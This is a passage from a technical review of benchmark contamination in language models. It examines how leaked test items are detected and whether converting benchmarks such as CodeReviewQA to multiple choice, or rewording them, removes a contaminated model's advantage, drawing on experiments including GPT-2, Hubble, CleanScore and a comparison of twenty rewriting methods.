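Li's own multiple-choice test also shows that finding no signs of contamination may mean little. Li measured perplexity on some of the quizzes behind MMLU, dated from 2017 to 2023, found no relation between date and perplexity, and concluded that the quizzes carried no significant risk of contamination. Yet Li also cites the LLaMA 2 developers' report that more than 16% of MMLU's items were contaminated. Both may be right, since Li tested a small sample, mostly from PDF files, on earlier models. But Li's result doesn't rule out contamination in the rest of the benchmark.

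Matching the source and format still leaves differences in date. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets built after a model's release to compare texts it had probably seen with texts it had not. A simple word-counting classifier found strong differences between the two groups in all six, without using the language model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) attributes such differences to the passage of time, small changes in data collection, and unusual texts that stand out even when the averages match. A model may therefore predict older texts more accurately because of their topics and wording, without having memorised them.

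Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by paraphrasing each item while keeping its format and reasoning. They agreed that text that was not in the model's training data would be ideal, but thought it hardly feasible to find new questions of the same difficulty for every benchmark.

They also checked that the method responds to memorization. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 items from a benchmark, kept another 1,000 unseen, and paraphrased both sets. Before this training, the model's predictions were only slightly worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, by about the same amount in both sets. After it, they were much worse on the paraphrases of the trained items. They were also somewhat worse on those of the unseen items, because the model had learned the benchmark's general style. A drop on the paraphrases therefore indicates memorization only to the extent that it is larger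 for the seen items than for the unseen ones.

Changing the format weakens the method more than paraphrasing does. Near the end of GSM8K solutions, ChatGLM-2 often predicted a different way of marking the final answer from the benchmark's, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it had trained on a reformatted copy. N-gram accuracy counts such predictions as failures, and they warn that it can detect only items that a model saw in their original format and wording. A contaminated model would therefore also score low on a deliberately reformatted test.

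### The missing control

To find out how much of the fall after conversion comes from memory, one would measure both formats on reviews written after the models' training ended. The models can't have memorised those reviews, so any fall must come from the change of format. Subtracting it leaves the part that memory could explain:

$$\text{excess fall}=(A_{\text{old, open}}-A_{\text{old, choice}})-(A_{\text{new, open}}-A_{\text{new, choice}})$$

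where $A$ is the 5-gram accuracy, "old" and "new" refer to the age of the reviews, and "open" and "choice" to the format. For Qwen, accuracy on the old reviews fell by 15.2 points. If accuracy on new reviews fell from 39% to 24%, the excess would be only 0.2 points, and the measurements would offer almost no evidence that conversion had done anything about memory. If it fell from 30% to 24%, the excess would be 9.2 points, and the case for conversion would be much stronger.

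Old and new reviews would still differ in topic and style. These differences matter less here than in the datasets that Meeus and colleagues criticised, because this control compares each review with its own rewrite. A difference that makes a review easier in both formats largely cancels out. It would not cancel out if, for example, newer reviews had longer revisions with more to copy.

A control with new reviews would have been feasible, since both models came out in 2024 and CodeReviewQA appeared in 2025. Lin and colleagues reject new reviews as a lasting solution because real reviews take time to accumulate, but a control needs only one batch. At their retention rate of 13%, 300 usable reviews would require about 2,300 raw ones, a quarter of their original dataset.

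### Known answers to unfamiliar questions

Even if the control showed that the model predicts the wording of the converted questions much less well, it could still have an unfair advantage, because a model can learn an answer without learning the wording of the question. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) created this situation deliberately, using the first 7B Llama model and seven reasoning puzzles that were newer than the model. In one puzzle, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat, the two cost €220 together, and the solver has to find the price of the hat (€5).

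Yax and colleagues mixed the puzzles into a set of 52,000 ordinary training examples, so that each puzzle came up 30 times during training. They trained one version of the model to predict both the question and the answer, one to predict only the answer when given the question, and one to predict only the question. A fourth version had no puzzles in its training data. Developers commonly train a model to predict only the answers when teaching it to follow instructions.

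LogProber uses only the question. It adds up the log probabilities of the question's tokens in order. In a familiar text, this running total soon levels off, because the model assigns each next token a probability close to 1. LogProber turns the shape of the curve into a score, and a score below 1 suggests contamination. The average score was 2.98 for the version not trained on the puzzles and −0.83 for the one trained on questions and answers. The version trained only on answers solved the puzzles with high accuracy, but LogProber found no sign of contamination. The version trained only on questions produced a strong contamination signal but showed no gain in accuracy.

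The result comes from only seven puzzles and one old model, but it shows that this can happen, and it applies directly to conversion. A model trained to produce revisions from code and comments might assign high perplexity to the text of a multiple-choice question and still select the right revision from memory.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Yax and colleagues leaked 100 MMLU questions, or 100 problems from the coding test BigCodeBench, to a Qwen2.5 model. The training data included 100 copies of each item, and the model went through the data five times. At their main learning rate (which sets how much each example changes the model), LogProber classified at least 98% of the items correctly. At a tenth of that rate, it detected only 13% of the leaked MMLU questions and 1% of the leaked coding problems.

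Yax and colleagues also tried a rival method, CDD, which samples many answers to a question and treats near-identical ones as a sign of contamination. On the coding problems at the low learning rate, CDD flagged 97% of the leaked items. Its precision of 68% implies that it also flagged about 46% of the items that had not leaked. It was therefore unreliable, but it did detect a leak that LogProber almost entirely missed. They suggest that a lightly trained model recalls answers more easily than questions because it has the whole question as a cue for the answer. On MMLU, CDD flagged every item, leaked or not, because a strong model is consistently confident on such questions anyway.

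### Detecting leaked multiple-choice items

N-gram methods can detect contamination well in multiple-choice tests if the options themselves have leaked. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. For each model and benchmark, the researchers picked 600 items that the model had answered wrongly and that had unusually high perplexity. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes and held back the other 300.

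Their n-gram detector gives the model the question and any earlier options and has it write the next option. It flags the item as leaked if the model comes close to reproducing at least one of the four options. They compared it with two other methods. One checks whether the model can still answer when it sees only the last seven words of the question. The other checks whether the model gives the original order of the options a higher probability than any other order. A variant of this second method needs less computation and uses only two options at a time.

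Hidayat and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that had leaked) and recall (the share of leaked items that the detector flagged). The n-gram detector reached 96–100% on HellaSwag and 82–88% on MMLU. It came first in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, although Hidayat and colleagues call it consistently the best in their summary. An order-based method beat it on MMLU for three of the four models, by up to about two points.

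The MMLU figures are also less impressive than they look. A detector that flagged every item would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. The n-gram detector caught at least 98% of the leaked MMLU items, but 20–30% of its flags were false. Many MMLU questions share stock options such as "True, False", which a model can produce without having been trained on the question.

This success does not carry over to a converted test. The detector works by having the model reproduce options that it trained on, and the options in a converted test are new by design. It would find few or no leaked items there, however well the model remembered the original task. The exception is a correct option that repeats the old answer, such as the developer's code in the revision question. (Other tests hide one option and have the model fill it in, which is a related idea.)

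A model can remember an item's options without learning which one is right. On the MMLU items that the detector flagged for each model, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 51% correctly, Qwen2.5-7B 64% and GPT-4o 87%. Some of these flags are probably false, but models also gave wrong answers to items that Hidayat and colleagues had deliberately leaked to them.

They then built a cleaned MMLU by removing every question that at least one model had answered correctly while also triggering the detector. This removed 46.6% of the benchmark, and scores fell, which they take as a sign that memorisation had raised them. But removing only questions that some model answered correctly would lower scores even if nothing had leaked. When they removed all flagged questions, whether or not a model had answered them correctly, the models' scores went up.

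### Signals after reinforcement learning

Later training can weaken the signs of contamination while leaving much of the score advantage in place. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on half of the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, together with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, using only problems from outside the benchmarks.

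They ran ten detectors before and after this second stage and scored each by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random leaked question above a random unleaked one (50% is chance). The detector closest to perplexity, which uses the average log probability of the model's own responses, fell from 75.5% to 61.3%. The best detector, LiRA, which also compares the model with a reference model, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%. With more reinforcement learning (156 steps), the detectors that need no reference model were close to chance.

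Wang and colleagues report that the contaminated model still scored 7.1 points too high after reinforcement learning, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same training, the advantage was 5.0 points (45.6% against 40.5%), down from 8.8 before. In their second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 7.4 to 6.3 points. The extra training may therefore have removed some of the advantage as well as the evidence for it, but much of the advantage remained.

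They traced the loss of evidence to clipping, a standard technique that limits how much one training step can change the model. Without clipping, the log-probability detector lost only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They attribute this to clipped training making correct solutions to unseen questions about as predictable as solutions to leaked ones, which removes the gap the detector relies on without making the model forget anything. Ordinary further training on clean examples did not have this effect.

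The measurements on CodeReviewQA avoid this problem because they used base models. But the models that evaluators most want to compare today have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning, so a weak signal from them would be poor evidence that a test is clean, whatever its format. Leaks at the end of training can be even harder to find. When Wang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on leaked questions with worked solutions, its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost all the detectors did about as well as guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not been trained on, so the leaked ones no longer stood out.

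## Experiments that leak a test in one format and examine the model in another

A model can show fewer signs of memorisation after conversion and still have an unfair advantage, so the most direct way to check whether conversion works is to contaminate a model on purpose. Researchers train the model on test items in one format, examine it on the same items in another, and compare its score with that of a model that never saw them. The few experiments of this kind used small models, and their results depend heavily on the choice of comparison model.

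### Learning a task and memorising its items

Training on leaked questions can raise a model's score either because the model memorises the answers or because it gets better at that kind of question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the second effect with a model that has seen 10,000 math problems in the style of GSM8K. That model may solve a new problem of the same kind by completing a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen only three would have to reason.

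Only the memorised answers give an advantage that a rewrite could be expected to remove. To isolate them, researchers need a second model that trains on equally many similar questions from outside the test. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{leaked}}-A_{\text{base}}=(A_{\text{leaked}}-A_{\text{unleaked}})+(A_{\text{unleaked}}-A_{\text{base}})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the test, "base" is the model without the extra training, and "unleaked" is the model trained on similar questions but not on the test itself. The first bracket measures the gain from training on these particular items, and the second measures the gain from training on similar questions.

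The balance between the two varies greatly from test to test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the 7B model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which requires multi-step reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had trained on and to 87.3% on the other half. Almost the whole gain came from learning the task. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on the trained half but only to 48.8% on the other, so most of that gain belonged to the items themselves. (Olmo's earlier training data already contained equivalents of every MBPP problem, so neither half was really new to it.)

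### GPT-2 and the Children's Book Test

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) ran an early experiment with both comparisons. They used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and divided each dataset into three equal parts: a training set, a test set, and a control set of similar items. They first trained GPT-2 further on either the test items or the control items, mixed with 10,000 ordinary web texts. Then they fine-tuned it on the training set, as a developer normally would. For the baseline, they did only the fine-tuning.

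One of the datasets was the Children's Book Test, which gives a passage from a children's book and asks for a missing word from a list of candidates. In the cross-format condition, Palavalli and colleagues deleted the wrong candidates from the items leaked to GPT-2, leaving only the passage, the question and the answer. They then tested the model with the full list. Converting a benchmark to multiple choice makes the same change, because it adds options to questions that may have leaked without them.

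The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with standard deviations over three random orderings of the data. The baseline scored 19.41 ± 0.99.

| Format of the extra training | Trained on the test items | Trained on similar items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With candidates, as in the test | 52.06 ± 0.88 | 44.19 ± 0.87 | 7.87 |
| Without wrong candidates | 51.46 ± 0.93 | 50.01 ± 0.86 | 1.45 |

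Compared with the unleaked controls, the advantage from the leak shrinks from 7.9 points in the same format to 1.5 across formats. Compared with the baseline, it barely changes, from 32.7 points to 32.1. The controls are the right comparison for judging conversion, because the baseline model also had much less practice with this kind of question.

The 1.5-point difference may be noise. Its standard error is about 0.7 points, and with only three runs per score, a difference of two standard errors is weak evidence. The 7.9-point difference is about eleven standard errors from zero.

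But the table is less favourable to conversion than these differences suggest. The two leaked models scored almost the same, and the leak's advantage shrank because the control model scored nearly six points higher when it was trained without wrong candidates. It isn't obvious why training in a different format from the test should help more. The high control score also left little room for a leak to raise the score further. When Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 directly on the test items, it scored only 54.27%. If that is roughly the most this model could reach, the leak closed about 78% of the remaining gap in the same format and about a third of it across formats, which is a clear reduction in the leak's effect but not a near-total one.

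### The reverse direction on SQuAD

Palavalli and colleagues also tested the opposite change on SQuAD, where the model reads a Wikipedia passage and writes a short answer. To leak the questions in a different format, they added three wrong options to each one. For a question about the name of Beyoncé's fan base, the leaked version lists "The Beehivers", "The Beyontourage" and "The Bey Flock" with the correct answer, "The Bey Hive".

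The baseline scored 41.76 ± 1.01. The same-format leak raised this to about 53.5 and the multiple-choice leak to 48.08 ± 0.91, so about half of the apparent gain remained. The corresponding unleaked controls scored 52.44 ± 0.89 and 51.30 ± 0.95, respectively. Relative to these controls, the same-format leak raised the score by only about one point, and the multiple-choice leak lowered it by 3.2 points.

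SQuAD is therefore a poor test of whether memorization carries over between formats, since GPT-2 gained so little from the leak even when the format stayed the same. The loss is harder to dismiss as chance, because it is more than four standard errors from zero. Perhaps the model learned to expect a list of options after those particular questions, and the fine-tuning did not fully undo this. GPT-2 also did worse when Palavalli and colleagues left the passage out of the leaked items, scoring 38.8%, below both the baseline and the unleaked control (44.6%). On the Children's Book Test, however, leaking items without the passage raised the score 5.7 points above the control, so a mismatch between the leaked and tested formats does not always lower scores.

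In the multiple-choice version of the SQuAD item, the text after the options is still "The Bey Hive" rather than a letter, so the experiment changed only the text around the answer. Conversion in the style of CodeReviewQA also changes the answer, because the model has to reply with a letter, so less of the advantage would probably survive there than in GPT-2.

Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to current models. Palavalli and colleagues tested only GPT-2, and note that larger models memorise more. They also leaked the items at the end of pretraining, which left the model little time to forget them. They could not check whether GPT-2's original training data already contained some of the items.

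### Test items planted throughout pretraining

A more realistic leak has to happen during the original training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model twice, once on ordinary text and once on text with test questions and other material planted in it. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The questions that appear zero times are the unleaked control, and because the assignment was random, they should be as hard as the leaked ones.

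Wei and colleagues planted one benchmark, WinoGrande, in two formats. Each item has a sentence with a blank and two candidates for it. A typical item would be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the _ is too big", with the candidates "trophy" and "suitcase". In the fill-in format, the planted text was the sentence with the correct word in place, and the test compared the probabilities the model gave the two completed sentences. In the multiple-choice format, the planted text was the sentence with its blank, a question with both options, and the correct answer, and the test compared the probabilities of the option labels. Each format had its own set of items.

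Memorising items in one format did not help the models answer them in the other. Items planted in the fill-in format gave no advantage when tested as multiple choice, the same format change made when a benchmark is converted. When items were planted as multiple choice, accuracy on the fill-in test fell as the number of copies rose. Wei and colleagues report that the models did worse on leaked items in a new format than on items they had never seen.

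If this is typical, conversion could make a contaminated model score below an equally capable clean one, which would also make the comparison unfair.

Wei and colleagues found another sign that the models had memorised little more than wording. WinoGrande items come in pairs in which a small change reverses the answer. In the example, changing "big" to "small" changes the right word from "trophy" to "suitcase". They leaked only one item of each pair, and the models did worse on the partners of leaked items than on unseen items. A model that has memorised "trophy" for one sentence will tend to repeat it for the partner, where it is wrong.

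There was also little sign that practice with the task helped. On questions with no copies in the training data, the models trained on planted tests generally did no better than those trained on ordinary text, apart from small gains on PopQA (short factual questions) and in some settings of HellaSwag. They did worse on WinoGrande. With GPT-2, by contrast, practice accounted for most of the gain. The amount of exposure may explain the difference, because all the planted material made up at most 0.08% of Hubble's training tokens, whereas GPT-2 had concentrated exposure and then further training on the same task.

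A simpler possible explanation for the failure to transfer to multiple choice is that most of these models could barely use that format. On MMLU, the versions without planted material scored 24.9% and 25.7% (1B) and 28.0% (8B, 100 billion tokens), all close to chance. Only the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens did clearly better, at 53.9%. MMLU also requires knowledge that small models lack, so these scores don't measure skill with the format alone. Still, a model that can't connect an option with its letter couldn't use a remembered answer on a multiple-choice test. This explanation doesn't apply to transfer from multiple choice to fill-in, because the fill-in test doesn't require that skill.

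Memory in these models was not always tied to one form. Wei and colleagues also added invented biographies to the training data, as exact copies for some models and as many different paraphrases for others. Given the rest of a biography as context, the 8B model trained on exact copies always picked the missing detail from a list of candidates, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. Given only the person's name, the 8B model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for frequently repeated biographies. By contrast, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions stayed at chance on the originals.

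In a real leak, a well-known bug fix may appear in a code repository, in the discussion of the bug, in release notes and in later copies of the file. A model trained on all these forms may recognise the fix in a multiple-choice question more easily than a model trained on 256 identical copies of a test item would recognise that item.

### How much exposure a leak needs

The number of copies could also affect which format reveals a leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models of 34 million to 344 million parameters whose training data contained the MATH test set up to 3,162 times. The models had to write out their solutions, and scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. In Hubble, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), where the model only has to assign a higher probability to the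 right ending than to the wrong ones. One copy also raised scores on PopQA, where the model has to write the answer, but those answers are only a few words long.

The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that a leak too weak to help a model write a bug fix might still help it choose one. Converting the test to multiple choice would then give the model an advantage it did not have on the open-ended version.

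### A leak that matches the scoring and one that does not

A later experiment shows that results depend heavily on the scoring method. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) leaked 100 ARC questions to StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, and kept another 100 as controls. They scored the model by the probability it assigned to each option's text, without showing it the list of options.

In their first attempt, the leaked items ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A." Training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as if the model had learned the material well, but its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. Accuracy on the controls rose by 4, so the net effect of the leak was −22 points. Like the WinoGrande result, this shows that a leak in the wrong form can do harm. In this case, the researchers found that the cause was a preference for whichever option came first in the leaked list.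 The model chose that option for 68% of the leaked questions, compared with 19% of questions it had never seen.

They then changed only the form of the leak, which now gave the question followed by the text of the correct answer, without the options or the letter. Accuracy rose from 46% to 100% on the leaked questions and from 40% to 45% on the controls, a net gain of 49 points. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave net gains of 46 to 50 points, and the same training without a leak gave a net change of −1 point. Opoku and Banahene had committed in advance to running only one ARC study, and they invite sceptical readers to discount this second one for that reason. The repetitions and the run without a leak make a chance result very unlikely, but all of these results come from one model.

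The successful leak also went from plain questions to multiple choice, as a conversion does. The model trained on plain questions and answers, then chose among four options and got every question right. The gain also extended to reworded versions of the questions. New distractors therefore don't protect a converted test scored by text if the correct option repeats the old answer. Scoring by letter may protect better, as the Hubble result suggests, but StableLM's 49 points show that the protection would come from the letter and not from the new options.

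### Practice with the new format

Even that protection can disappear, depending on what else the model has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models were trained on plain statements of facts, such as the capitals of countries. They answered correctly only 1.2% of the time when tested on the same facts in two other forms, a list and an unfinished statement ending in a colon. Some practice with those forms raised accuracy, even when the practice used other facts. At the 5% level of exposure, accuracy reached 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when the models saw reworded statements instead. The practice worked nearly as well when it paired countries with the wrong capitals, so the models must have been learning how to respond to the form rather than the facts themselves.

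This suggests that a leak in one format may not help a model in another because the model has never learned to answer in the new format, and that general practice can fix this. Multiple-choice questions are among the most common kinds of test material, and current models have had far more practice with them than GPT-2 or most of the Hubble models. A current model could therefore use a remembered bug fix on a converted test even if its developer never trained it on that test or knew the test existed. One could settle this by leaking an open-ended coding task to a recent model that is already good at multiple choice, then testing it with lettered options against an unleaked control.

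*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design, with facts instead of code. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts, and the researchers mixed these into the training data of Llama and Gemma models. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. Accuracy rose, so something learned from ordinary prose carried over to multiple choice. It rose least for models trained on structured lists of the facts and more for those trained on the varied documents, which fits the Hubble biographies. However, the researchers caution that the models may have been relying on the general character of the invented material instead of the individual facts. The gain therefore does not isolate memory of those facts, which is the same problem that made the GPT-2 baseline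 misleading.

Practice with multiple choice can also affect comparisons between models when no test has leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. They had no such lead on ARC and HellaSwag when scored by the text of the answer, but they did lead when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. Since only the format changed, memory of the questions is an unlikely explanation, and the newer models had probably had more practice with multiple choice.

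Converting a benchmark to multiple choice can therefore reduce the advantage of having seen the test but favor models with more multiple-choice practice. Phi-4 overtakes Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on CodeReviewQA, which could reflect more experience with multiple choice as easily as less exposure to the original reviews. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same practice before the test. When they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared. The method requires extra computation and many suitable questions, which for code review would mean converting many more reviews than the 900 in the test.

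## Experiments on rewording and altering leaked questions

Researchers have tested conversion to multiple choice less thoroughly than other ways of rewriting a leaked test. They have reworded questions, translated them, reordered the options, added wrong options and written new questions on the same topics. Light rewrites mostly left the effects of a leak in place. Rewrites heavy enough to remove those effects also changed which questions could be answered by a model that had not seen the test.

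### Reworded and translated leaks

Early experiments trained a model on a rewritten copy of a test and then gave it the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test items. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, training on rewritten solutions raised CodeLlama 13B's score from 36.0% to 81.1%. The baselines are the same models before this extra training, so the gains include practice with the task as well as memory of the items. A search for exact copies would not have found the leak.

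Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count a reworded, translated or reformatted test item in the training data as a direct leak, just as they do an exact copy, because keeping the test private would have prevented both.

Tests for memorisation can also miss leaks that have been translated. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA3-8B on a Spanish translation of MMLU and tested it on the English original. Its score rose from 63.8% to 80.6%, but its n-gram accuracy on the English text, a measure of memorisation, fell from 10.0% to 2.4%, which made it appear less contaminated than the clean model. Training on the English questions instead raised n-gram accuracy to 73.3%.

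### Fidelity and contamination resistance

If a contaminated model scores lower on a rewritten test, the rewrite may have removed its advantage or just made the questions harder. Even if its score returns to the clean model's average, that is weak evidence that the advantage is gone, because the two models may be getting different questions right. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares results question by question.

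They use two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the rewritten test as on the original. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result stays the same after it has trained on the original test. Let $D$ be the original test, $D^S$ the version produced by rewriting method $S$, $M$ the clean model, and $M^D$ the same model after training on $D$. $R$ is the list of results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

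$$\text{Fidelity}(S)=1-H\left(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\right)$$

$$\text{Resistance}(S)=1-H\left(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of questions on which two lists differ, divided by the total number of questions.

The following example has five questions.

| Model and test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
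| Clean model, rewritten test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, rewritten test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The first two rows differ on questions 2, 3 and 4, so fidelity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The last two rows differ only on question 5, so resistance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The contaminated model scores 60% on the rewritten test, the same as the clean model on the original, but their results match only on question 1. Comparing average scores alone would miss this and make the rewrite look like a complete success.

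A good rewrite needs both high fidelity and high resistance. Leaving the test unchanged guarantees a fidelity of 1, and replacing it with an unrelated test would probably give high resistance.

### Twenty rewriting methods compared

Sun and colleagues began with 14 open models and kept the 10, ranging from 3 to 34 billion parameters, that passed three contamination checks on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Passing these checks does not prove that a model had not trained on the questions. But none of the models could have trained on the fifth benchmark, RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, because it came out too late, in December 2024.

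They leaked each benchmark to each model at two strengths. For the mild leak, they trained the model for one pass on three copies of the test mixed with 20,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. For the intensive leak, they trained it for three passes on the test alone. GPT-4o then produced the rewrites. Sixteen of the 20 rewriting methods make one or several changes to each question but keep its meaning. The other four produce a new question based on the old one.

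One of the combined methods, MPA, adds background text, rewords the question and the options, adds a wrong option and shuffles the order. The table gives averages over the 10 models on MMLU.

| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Added wrong options | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
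| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New analysis questions | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Without any rewrite, the mild leak changed the result on 11.8% of the questions. The average gain was 6.9 points, so about 9.4% of the questions went from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. MPA reduced the share of results changed by the leak only to 9.9%, and it changed the clean models' results on 31.4% of the questions. The new analysis questions cut that share to 3.0%, but they changed the clean models' results even more often.

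This trade-off arises because a model that has learned a leaked answer can often use it when the rewritten question keeps that answer. Changing the answer makes the leak of little use, but it also gives the clean model a different task. In CodeReviewQA, the location question is therefore likely to resist leaks better than the revision question, which keeps the old answer as an option.

Adding wrong options is the change most similar to conversion, and it had no useful effect on resistance (0.876 against 0.882). It differs somewhat from conversion because the old wrong options stayed in place and the model could still recognise them. Even so, the result does not support the idea that unfamiliar distractors alone protect a test.

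Sun and colleagues tested 16 methods that preserve a question's meaning, and none significantly raised resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks. MPA and a similar combination did so on some of them, including MMLU. All four methods that write new questions significantly raised resistance on both benchmarks where they were tested, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

Resistance also has a weakness, because Sun and colleagues had no comparison model trained on similar questions. Some of the 11.8% may therefore come from practice with the task, which a rewrite that preserves the task would not be expected to remove.

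### Why some rewrites had low fidelity

Some rewrites damaged the questions. MPA changed the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" to be about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In an ARC-Challenge question about which statement best describes the Sun's effect on the oceans, the correct option is that it influences the formation of waves. GPT-4o added a supposedly wrong option stating that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity. This is true, since solar heating causes evaporation, so the new question has two defensible answers. Writing distractors for a converted test carries the same risk.

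New questions may also have been too easy, and high resistance is of little use if it comes from questions that almost every model can answer. If a clean model gets every new question right, a leak can't improve its results, so resistance will be close to 1. Fidelity will then equal the model's accuracy on the original test. The figures for the three methods that extend a question to test recall, application or analysis fit this pattern. The clean models answered roughly 60% of the original MMLU questions and 70% of the original ARC-Challenge questions correctly, as estimated from the changes that Sun and colleagues report after the leaks. The fidelity of the three methods was 0.655–0.666 on MMLU and 0.728–0.766 on ARC-Challenge. This doesn't prove that the new questions were easy, and Sun and colleagues show one that became much more complex.

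On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese appears to do well on both measures, raising resistance to the mild leak from 0.709 to 0.966 with a fidelity of 0.962. The high fidelity means little, because the clean models could answer hardly any questions about invented facts in either language. Resistance rose because the contaminated models had memorised English answers that they could not have worked out, and they seldom produced them when the question was in Chinese. The same translation made almost no difference to resistance on MMLU (0.880 against 0.882) or GSM8K (0.744 against 0.748). So the effect of a rewrite depends on what the model learned from the leak, and a method that protects one test may fail on another.

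None of the 20 methods converts open-ended questions to multiple choice. GSM8K and RepliQA stayed open-ended, so these experiments do not directly measure the fidelity or resistance of conversion.

CodeReviewQA's scores give a rough upper limit on fidelity. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the exact revision for 48.7% of the 900 reviews and chose the right one for 90.9% of the 756 reviews that have a hard revision question. Even if all its exact revisions were among those 756, it would have written the right code for only 58% of them. Given that gap, its written and multiple-choice results must differ on at least 33% of the 756 reviews, so fidelity is at most 0.67, about as low as for the entirely new MMLU questions. The limit is rough because nobody knows whether Qwen saw these reviews in training, and because exact match marks some good revisions as wrong.

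### Results that change without a leak

Low fidelity doesn't mean that a rewrite tests a different ability. Reordering the options doesn't change the wording of an MMLU item, yet it changed the clean models' results on 18.6% of the questions, probably in large part because the models choose inconsistently between options.

Open-ended questions show similar instability. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models reworded questions from four tests without leaking anything to them. They checked automatically that each new version asked for the same information, and human annotators agreed with 92–98% of a sample. Average accuracy typically changed by 0–5%, but the result changed on up to 23% of the questions, in both directions. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, for example, the most common answer across the reworded versions differed from the answer to the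 original on 12.7% of the questions, even though accuracy by this majority vote was 1.5 points higher. (On factual questions, the 23% includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer.)

A fidelity of 0.8 may be little worse than ordinary rewording would produce. A lower score on reworded questions is weak evidence of memorisation. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the different wordings than on the original questions. The models may have memorised the originals, since GSM8K is widely available, or the new wording may have been harder to follow. Only a comparison with a model that had not been trained on the questions could distinguish these explanations.

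Chance also matters when a model samples its answers at random. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a clean model twice, sampling one answer per question each time, and the results differed on about 19% of the questions. Comparing two such runs would therefore give a fidelity of about 0.81 even if no questions had been rewritten. Sun and colleagues avoided this on the multiple-choice tests by taking the most probable option. Hou and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers per question and compared how often the model was right, which reduced the average difference between two runs to 4.1 percentage points.

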